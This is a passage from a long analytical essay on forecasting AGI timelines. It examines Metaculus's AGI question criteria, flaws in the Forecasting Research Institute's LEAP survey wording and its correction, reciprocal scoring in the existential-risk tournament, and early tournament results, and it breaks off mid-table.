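Both questions require a "unified" system, so a developer can't combine four specialised programs to qualify. For the older question, the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game. The harder question has a similar rule, with the model car in place of the game, which the software researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes. He considers GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does well on a wide range of tests, but observes that Metaculus has stricter criteria even for weak AGI.

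What counts as one system isn't always clear. A language model might pass instructions to a separate program that controls a robot arm, then describe what the arm is doing. Someone could call this one system because the model gives the instructions, or two because the model can't move the arm itself. Neither example in the rule settles this, since the model could explain and report either way.

### Why the easier question is still open

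By 2026, AI models were doing well on much harder tests than those in the older question about weakly general AI, yet that question was still unresolved. Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be difficult for AI, to reach 96.5% before 2027.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the question's four tests as reportedly passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass all four, and these are three different models. A newer model might well pass all three, but someone would still have to show that it met the exact conditions.

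The conversation test refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges exchanged text messages with a program and a person at the same time and tried to identify the program. It ran for the last time in 2019, without judges. The clause doesn't require anyone to win the actual prize, so a similar test could still satisfy it, but no organisers remain to say which tests are similar enough. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), did depend on the prize itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.

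How hard the judges try also matters. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the prize is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. On an exam, a system can make up for a weak area by doing well elsewhere, but a judge who finds the weak area can keep asking about it. In the discussion of *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one person pointed out that GPT-4 was bad at most board games and that a judge could easily play one by text. A model that passes a casual conversation test might fail with a more determined judge, so Mollick's count isn't conclusive.

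The maths clause requires the system to work from images of the exam pages and to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The second condition gets harder to meet as developers use more data. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, probably including many old exams, and their developers rarely publish a full list. A model could get every answer right and still not qualify, or outsiders might be unable to tell whether it does. The Winograd clause, which tests whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, is less of an obstacle. But it requires a robust version such as WinoGrande, so a good score on the original test may not be enough.

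Montezuma's Revenge was difficult for older AI systems because a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. The clause limits practice to the equivalent of 100 hours and allows "just visual inputs and standard controls", presumably because it was meant for systems that learn the game from scratch. A modern language model may already have read guides to the game, and it is unclear whether that breaks the rule about inputs. Metaculus forecasters seemed to expect that AI would soon be able to learn the game quickly. In November 2025, their median for *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes, was April 2026.

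The obstacle may just be that nobody has run the tests. The question can resolve through a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers", but a company gains little by announcing that its model can explore 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game. One participant in the discussion thought that, if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when the company would find it worthwhile. Another raised the possibility that a text-based system would fail only because it didn't play Montezuma's Revenge. By Mollick's count, the game was the only unmet requirement in early 2026.

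If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be long before the vote. On 26 October 2026, a quarter of the forecast probability was still on dates before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may have expected the judges to accept a system that was already public, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

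### The model Ferrari

The harder question has fewer problems with old exams and contests. Most of its difficulty probably comes from the robotics task, in which the system must assemble the car without human control once it has suitable hardware and instructions. A single demonstration of this or an equivalent task is enough.

In February 2025, Ånestrand thought robotics was probably the limiting factor, provided that APPS didn't contain too many errors. GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, just below the requirement, and coding was improving quickly. But most of the best models had no published result on either MMLU or APPS. GPT-4 had scored only 22% on APPS, and Ånestrand had to guess that OpenAI's newer o3 model would score above 50%, based on its results on a different coding test. Developers tend to move on to harder benchmarks when old ones become too easy, so a system may be able to meet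 the clause's requirement before anyone publishes a score showing this.

Another Metaculus forecast supports Ånestrand's view of robotics. In October 2025, the median for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was May 2029. The median for the full question was June 2033, so forecasters apparently expected the remaining requirements to take another four years. Only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the full question, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

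The criteria also seem to have changed while people were forecasting. In February 2025, Ånestrand quoted a requirement of at least 75% on every MMLU subject and an average of 90%. Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026 includes only the average. The change probably had little effect on the median if the robot was the main obstacle, but forecasts made before and after it weren't for exactly the same event.

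Some critics think the question will resolve too late. rocket, in *rocket's Shortform*, argues that AI abilities are uneven and that an expert judge in an adversarial Turing test can concentrate on the weakest ones. By the time a system matches people even on those, it will probably be far better than people at most other things. Governments and companies would have been dealing with very powerful AI for some time before the question resolved. For someone interested in risk, the date when AI can automate AI research may matter more.

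Others think the question could resolve too early. A system might pass a conversation test, two benchmarks and a model-building exercise without being able to work independently for weeks or come up with new ideas. In a play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator declining to call the system that resolves the question AGI, but seven traders are too few to tell us much. Both criticisms can be right, because the question requires some abilities that a dangerous system wouldn't need and omits others that it would. Carlsmith's premises are about planning and gaining power, which neither of Metaculus's questions tests directly.

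### What the changing dates measure

The two Metaculus medians have changed by very different amounts since the XPT ended.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
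| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2022 and October 2026, the median for the harder question moved about ten years closer, while the median for the easier question hardly moved. Forecasters may have judged the easier tests well in 2022. But between August 2025 and July 2026, the easier question's median moved 16 months later, even though AI was improving faster than most people had expected. A plausible reason is that the contest had lapsed and there was a lack of interest in running the tests. Each month without a resolution is evidence that nobody will settle the question soon, whatever the best models can do.

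By late October 2026, both medians had moved earlier again, by about a year for the easier question and almost two years for the harder one. The middle half of the forecast for the harder question still ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A third Metaculus forecast, in October 2026, put the median time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI at 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general AI system". Taken literally, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will probably arrive before general AI. This may be partly because different people answered the questions, but the order makes some sense if forecasters expected a superintelligent system to exist before anyone had demonstrated a robot that could build the model Ferrari.

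A less detailed definition avoids these problems but requires more trust in the judge. Ånestrand looked at a set of Manifold questions that described AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, with no list of tests and no robot. In February 2025, the forecast on these questions was a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, whereas Metaculus's median for the harder question was 2030. He preferred Manifold's wording because he thought AI could transform the world without robots, though he accepted it was more subjective.

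On other markets, traders bet on whether OpenAI would announce during 2025 that it had created AGI. They put the chance at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, while Manifold traders put the chance that AGI would arrive that year at only 14%. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company can make one for publicity or hold back for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed to define AGI as an AI system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would therefore have had a financial interest in the outcome of a question that it could settle with its own statement.

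## Letting a future panel decide the answer

A question about whether OpenAI will announce AGI needs no definition of AGI, because OpenAI decides what counts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by FRI, uses the same method for some questions, but the answer depends on what panel members say at a later date. The panel has less to gain from the answer than OpenAI does.

Question writers let a future judge or panel decide because a list of tests, like Metaculus's, leaves out much of what people mean by general AI and can go out of date. The term can then stay broad and the question can still get a definite answer, since anyone can count votes. The drawback, as with the XPT's question about Nick Bostrom, is that forecasters also have to predict the judge. A panel's decision depends less on one person's standards, but its members may share a bias, change their standards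 or leave.

### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Participants answer five or six forecasting questions roughly once a month and explain their reasoning. FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, and gives prizes for accuracy and the best rationales.

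FRI settles questions with published data or commissioned research where it can, and otherwise plans to ask the panel for a "nowcast", its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. That estimate can be wrong. This risk doesn't arise when the question is how many panelists will hold some opinion, because the panel's opinion is then the outcome.

The result therefore depends on who is on the panel. In the first survey, people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while people working at top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) weights the answers to correct for such differences, and found that reducing the weight of people with ties to effective altruism made no meaningful difference to the overall forecasts. Membership will also change over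 time. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project, so FRI would have to extend it or bring its members back to hold a vote at the end of 2030.

### A majority vote on AGI

In April and May 2026, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

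- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Participants also forecast the year of the agreement, assuming it happened. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

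These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. When that chance is included, the experts' medians imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Agreement becomes more likely than not around 2057, seven years after the headline date. The superforecasters' medians imply a 40% chance by 2047. In May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI existing by 2070. The people and definitions were different, so this is only a rough sign that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner.

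The definition leaves the panel less to decide than Bostrom would have left it, but its members would still need to use judgement. Nobody is likely to test an AI system in every non-physical occupation, and by 2050 it will be hard to say how well a good accountant worked in 2025. A lenient majority might overlook a few occupations where people were still better. Read literally, the question would resolve yes if the panel agreed once, even if it later changed its mind. The average expert in the first survey was 37, so a vote late in the century would need an almost entirely new panel.

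A footnote to the same report gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. Anyone who quotes the footnote alongside the 2050 date may be describing a different event from the one the panel forecast.

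### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

FRI's first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked a vaguer question. It described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress". In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

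The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts if the system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more for the same working time.

On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The median for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%.

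Murphy and colleagues originally reported these percentages as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and cited this as evidence that experts expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. A footnote said that FRI had asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, but FRI had asked what share of panelists would choose it. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the result as the experts' odds on the tech leaders' timeline.

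### Three different questions

In December 2025, titotal, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, published an analysis of the mistake. The table shows the three questions FRI confused and how someone might answer each in titotal's example.

| Question | Where it appeared | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is rapid progress? | The reported result | 23% |
| How probable is it that panelists will choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario? | The footnote | 36% |
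| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule |

Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it doesn't happen, she thinks there is still a 20% chance, because the panel might overestimate progress. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is:

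(0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2) = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

Ana should therefore answer about 36%, although she thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. Her answer should be above 23% even if the panel isn't biased towards "rapid". For example, if she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, she should answer 28%. She thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so she should expect the panel to be more likely to choose "rapid" wrongly than to reject it wrongly.

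### Predicting a share of the panel

The survey question about shares is harder. Suppose Ana now thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it otherwise. She has to give one number for two different outcomes, and the best number depends on how FRI scores her forecast.

FRI scores estimates of this kind by squared error. If Ana answers s, her expected error is:

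0.23(0.9 − s)² + 0.77(0.2 − s)²

This is smallest when s is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, again 36.1%. (The post gives 35% because it rounds to whole members of an imaginary panel of 57.) If FRI used absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, Ana should answer 20%, because that is the more likely share.

| Ana's answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
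|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36.1% | 0.087 | 0.248 |

Lower is better in both columns, so Ana should not answer 23%, her actual probability of rapid progress, under either rule.

Absolute error would also hide most of what she believes, because her best answer would be 20% whether she gave rapid progress a 5% or a 45% chance. With squared error, her answer rises steadily with her probability, but we can't infer that probability from her answer without knowing how she expects the panel to vote. If she expected the panel to split as in the example, an answer of 23% would mean that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she expected 90% of panelists to be right either way, the same answer would mean that she gave it a 16% chance. If she thought that only half the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would choose "rapid" wrongly, it would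 mean a 46% chance. FRI didn't ask participants how they expected the panel to vote, so an average answer of 23% could come from very different beliefs about AI.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, illustrated the problem with a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all of them will give the same answer, so Bouchard argued that a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, while one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%. That is the best strategy if forecasts are scored by absolute error. If they are scored by squared error, the forecasters should answer 51% and 49%, which match their probabilities.

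FRI's question would work in the same way if everyone on the panel were sure to recognise the right scenario. But its members already disagreed in 2025 about what they were seeing. One expert wrote that there was wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". The panel will probably be split in 2030 too, so the share choosing "rapid" can't be treated as the probability of the rapid scenario.

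Participants may have misread FRI's question. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey. Shares of a panel and probabilities both add up to 100%, so participants who misread the question wouldn't have noticed from the form of their answers. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted that he had confused a scenario's share of the votes with its chance of getting the most votes. He took his mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. FRI had already excluded another question, on AI in school classrooms, because participants had interpreted it in opposite ways.

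### An ambitious slow scenario

Bouchard also objected that FRI's lowest option already assumed a lot of progress. This objection would apply even if FRI had asked for probabilities. In that option, the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though they are slower than most people and need occasional guidance.

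Bouchard considered the "slow" scenario close to AGI, if not AGI already, and put the chance of AI having the abilities it described by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. There was no option for less progress, so someone who expected AI to stall and someone who expected every detail of the slow scenario would both have had to predict votes for "slow". The label might also have influenced people by suggesting that this much progress was the least they should expect.

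Murphy and colleagues described the scenario very differently in their summary, where they said the average expert gave a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements. Connacher Murphy, the first author, told Bouchard that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another reader replied that the question therefore mixed disagreements about the future with those about current AI.

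Murphy pointed out that the words "best matching" allow for progress slower than the slow scenario, since "slow" would still be the closest of the three. He also said that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions allowed for very low impact. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, doubted that most participants saw the slow scenario as a high bar, because they had given it only 28%.

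Murphy's point means that the question can resolve even if AI stalls. But the 28% also covers futures with much less progress than the slow scenario describes, so it isn't a forecast that the events in that scenario will happen. Tereick's argument is weaker because, as Bouchard replied, people could just as easily have cited a high figure for "slow" as proof that the wording hadn't misled participants. Researchers could test the effect of the wording by giving different people different versions of the question. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for very powerful AI was 2047 when the question was about automating tasks and 2116 when it was about automating occupations.

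For household robots, Bouchard could cite a Metaculus forecast with a median of mid-2032, though the comparison is loose because that question has more detailed requirements than FRI's scenario. Her doubts about software look less convincing. In May 2026, the testing organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about three hours. That result makes a 1 in 1,000 chance hard to defend for the software part of the scenario, even though the tasks weren't freelance jobs.

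### FRI's correction and defence

FRI accepted some of the criticism. Murphy agreed that the results should mention "best matching". By early December 2025, FRI had also changed the paper and its announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario is the closest match. The new wording is faithful to the survey, but it may still misreport what participants meant, because nobody knows how many of them were answering one of the other two questions.

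titotal also reported FRI's reasons for asking about the panel at all. One was scoring. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, so FRI couldn't score direct forecasts of it, but it can count votes. titotal accepted this as a reason to include some questions that can be scored, but still wanted to know what the experts themselves believed.

Ezra Karger of FRI gave another reason. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who would say that progress was rapid whatever happened. By asking Bob to predict other experts' answers, FRI could separate his view from theirs and reward him for being accurate. titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two. One person might predict a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it. Another might give the same number because they think the panel will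 choose at random.

Karger also thought the problem had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the paper as a whole, but thought it mattered because few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

The finding that depended most on the 23% was that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do. The paper supports it with two other comparisons. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Elon Musk had suggested that all jobs might be gone by then. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. Neither comparison is as direct as the 23% seemed. Employment depends on how much companies use AI as well as on what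 it can do, and the paper says it is unclear what the company leaders' predictions imply for the mathematics problems. The finding is probably still right, but the survey doesn't show how unlikely the experts thought rapid progress was.

### Changes since the correction

titotal suggested three questions to replace the original one:

- How likely is each level of progress?
- How likely is each level to be the panel's most common choice?
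- If progress is rapid, what share of the panel will say so?

Answers about how likely each level of progress is would show what people believed, but FRI couldn't score them. FRI could settle the question about the most common choice by counting votes. Before FRI could score the question about the panel's share, someone would have to decide whether progress had been rapid. In titotal's version, each respondent makes that decision, which could work if FRI asked the same people again in 2030.

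LEAP asked about the scenarios again in February and March 2026, and the median expert's answer for rapid progress was still 20%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared this with a separate survey, in which the median expert gave the rapid scenario 10%. They suggest that differences in timing and participants could explain the gap. The separate survey had a much larger share of economists, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the median among economists alone was also 20% in LEAP and 10% in the separate survey. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP's answers as probabilities, which would not be accurate for the question as FRI worded it in 2025.

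In his reply to Bouchard, Murphy said LEAP would test how much the wording of its questions affected the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute included no results from such tests in its June 2026 report. It said the latest survey had asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, but didn't give the forecasts.

The AGI question in that survey avoids the problem of shares because it asks for the probability of a majority vote. FRI could therefore calculate Brier scores for the forecasts once the result was known. But the answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. Someone who answers 80% may be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 but doubt that most panelists will admit it. Someone else who answers 80% may think AGI is less likely than 80% but expect the panel to declare it too early.

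## Rewarding forecasts on events decades away

LEAP's panel might not agree that AGI exists until late in the century, if ever, so some of the people who forecast its vote may not live to see their scores. Better criteria can't fix this. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of how well people foresee slow political change, used questions about national borders and nuclear powers that Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. The last of them became resolvable in 2022, and the XPT's questions about 2100 will take more than twice as long.

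Forecasts of extinction are also hard to reward, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a prize if it happened. Suppose the organisers promise to pay Ana in 2100 according to her Brier score. She believes the probability of extinction is q and reports p. She can lose money only if people survive, so her expected penalty is (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p is zero, whatever she believes. Even if she thought extinction was 90% likely, she would do best by reporting 0%.

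### Paying for predictions of other forecasts

The XPT's organisers dealt with both problems through reciprocal scoring. On the long-run questions, each participant gave three numbers:

1. their own forecast of the event
2. a prediction of the superforecasters' median forecast
3. a prediction of the experts' median forecast

The organisers rewarded participants for the second and third numbers, which they could check against the real medians without waiting for 2100.

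The method comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, who divided forecasters into two teams and based each person's prize on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Applied to the XPT's two predictions, the same rule gives a penalty of:

(s − S)² + (e − E)²

Here s and e are the participant's predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' medians, and S and E are the actual medians. For extinction from AI by 2100, S was 0.38% and E was 3%. The table shows two imaginary participants, with penalties in squared percentage points.

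| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.01 |
| Ben | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.26 |

Ana's own forecast is far above both medians, but it isn't part of the formula, so she still wins easily. Almost all of Ben's penalty comes from underestimating the experts. If he had predicted 0.04% for the superforecasters, about a tenth of the true figure, his penalty would have risen by only 0.11. As with the Brier score, large relative mistakes about small probabilities add little to the penalty.

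In the 2021 design, forecasters gave a single number as both their own forecast and their prediction of the other team. Someone in Ana's position would have had to choose between reporting her belief of 20% and earning the prize. The XPT let her do both, so her disagreement with the crowd was at least on record. But this rule rewarded her only for predicting the medians, so further work on whether 20% was right would have earned her nothing unless it also improved those predictions. The XPT's prizes for useful rationales gave her some other reason to do that work.

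### When honest forecasting is the best strategy

Karger and colleagues illustrate the basic problem with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to say 0, nobody can gain by doing the modelling. The same is true if everyone expects the others to say 100 million. Agreement on any of the three answers is therefore stable, including the two that take little or no effort.

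The lazy outcomes disappear when three conditions all hold. At least one forecaster must always do the serious work, and the others must know this. The prize must be large enough to justify the effort. Everyone must also believe that people who do the work will arrive at the same answer.

The last condition is hard to meet for AI risk. The two groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration were still far apart after eight weeks of debate. A participant who had seen such disagreement would have no reason to expect careful thinkers to converge on her own answer.

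The paper also has a model in which forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. If α is the weight that Ana gives to the truth and π is the weight of the prize, her best single forecast is a weighted average:

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

Suppose she thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely, expects the others to average 2%, and gives the prize three times the weight of the truth. She should then report (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, which is 4%. She reports her true belief only if she expects the others' average to match it. In the model, she does expect this, because each forecaster is assumed to have a separate, unbiased piece of evidence about the truth and to know nothing else about what the others think. Her own evidence is then her best guide both to the truth and to their answers. Under these assumptions, a bigger prize also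 makes people work harder, since better evidence brings their answers closer to those of others with good evidence.

Forecasters who unknowingly share a bias can report honestly and predict one another well but still agree on the wrong number. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also warned that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other side's answer from its reputation, as when a team assumes "China hawks" are obsessed with biological war and copies the answer it expects from them. They planned to prevent this by using superforecasters, whose prior views were supposed to be hard to guess. The XPT's participants, however, had to predict two named groups with which they had spent months discussing these risks. They had probably learned that many AI experts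 were worried and many superforecasters weren't, and could have used this to predict each group without thinking any further about AI.

The incentive can go wrong in other ways. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have read it. The 2021 paper proposes large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the paper recommends keeping team membership anonymous.

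The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* argued for the method using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the stable one. But other numbers can also become Schelling points. One reader of the XPT's report counted seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk, four of which were 5%. A participant guessing the experts' median could have started from 5% whether or not those estimates were accurate.

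### Two tests in 2020 and 2021

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and their co-authors tested the method by asking members of the public ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, while the control group's prizes were drawn at random. The panel answered the same questions and competed for accuracy prizes.

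The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better. The first measure uses only people's central estimates. The second also uses the high and low estimates they gave to express their uncertainty.

| Group | People | Central estimates | All estimates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
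| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the panel did about as well on central estimates as those who tried to predict the events, and clearly better than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward people when nobody can check their answers, describes the small loss of accuracy as statistically insignificant, which is true only of the first measure (p = 0.40). On the second, the group rewarded for accuracy did significantly better (p = 0.03).

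This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on questions about the next few weeks, but much weaker evidence for questions about 2100. The people whose answers served as the target were competing to be accurate about real events, so anyone who predicted their answers well was indirectly predicting those events. The XPT's medians for the end of the century were not backed by a competition of this kind.

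The other test, in the summer of 2020, was closer to the XPT in this respect. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 hypothetical policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody could observe the deaths under policies the government didn't adopt, so each person's bonus depended on the other team's medians. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83.

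Two of their forecasts did have observable answers, because they were for total deaths in 2020 and 2021. The combined median for 2020, made in August of that year, was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost three times as many by the end of September. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies well, although later studies found only weak evidence for a strict stay-at-home order, which they had ranked as the best single measure.

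After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. That is a small difference, but they had little reason to expect the other team's views on masks to differ much from their own. An XPT participant who was worried about AI could have expected the other team's views to differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

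### What good reciprocal scores say about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of both catastrophe and extinction risk, among superforecasters and experts alike. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring domain experts' estimates were in many cases about a tenth of their group's, though the top fifth of the roughly 30 AI experts is only about six people.

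One explanation is that reciprocal scores identify good forecasters. Predicting a group's median requires knowing the main arguments and judging how much weight informed people will give them, which should also help in forecasting events. There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, makes a similar case for measures based on other people's forecasts. It estimates that separating skill from luck takes about 100 questions, and that the project needed nine months to build up good enough records. Comparing people's forecasts with one another could identify capable forecasters much sooner. If this explanation is right, the best scorers' low estimates deserve extra weight.

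The other explanation is that the scores mostly measure how well someone knows a small community. Superforecasters did better than experts overall, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Many of them had worked on the same platforms, learned the same habits (such as starting from how often similar events have happened) and read each other's reasoning. If they were better at predicting opinions in general, they should have had an advantage in predicting the experts too.

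The link between low estimates and better scores could arise even if forecasters didn't differ in skill or knowledge. Suppose five people forecast 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%, and each assumes that the group's median will equal their own forecast. The two lowest forecasters miss the actual median of 0.4% by less than half a percentage point, while the two highest miss it by 4.6 and 19.6 points. Under a squared-error rule, the people with low estimates score far better merely because probabilities can't go far below a median that is already close to zero.

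The journal version of the tournament's results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that people projected their own views onto others. The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme for the long run but not for the short run. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

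That may be part of it, but people who expect AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and unusual ones for 2100. They may also be right to fear AI even though they were wrong about how many other forecasters share their fears.

### The first XPT answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* counts 172 XPT questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The total presumably treats different dates for the same event as separate questions. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, with educated members of the public, and with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that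 the current trend would continue.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of XPT participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

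The groups had equal overall scores but differed clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
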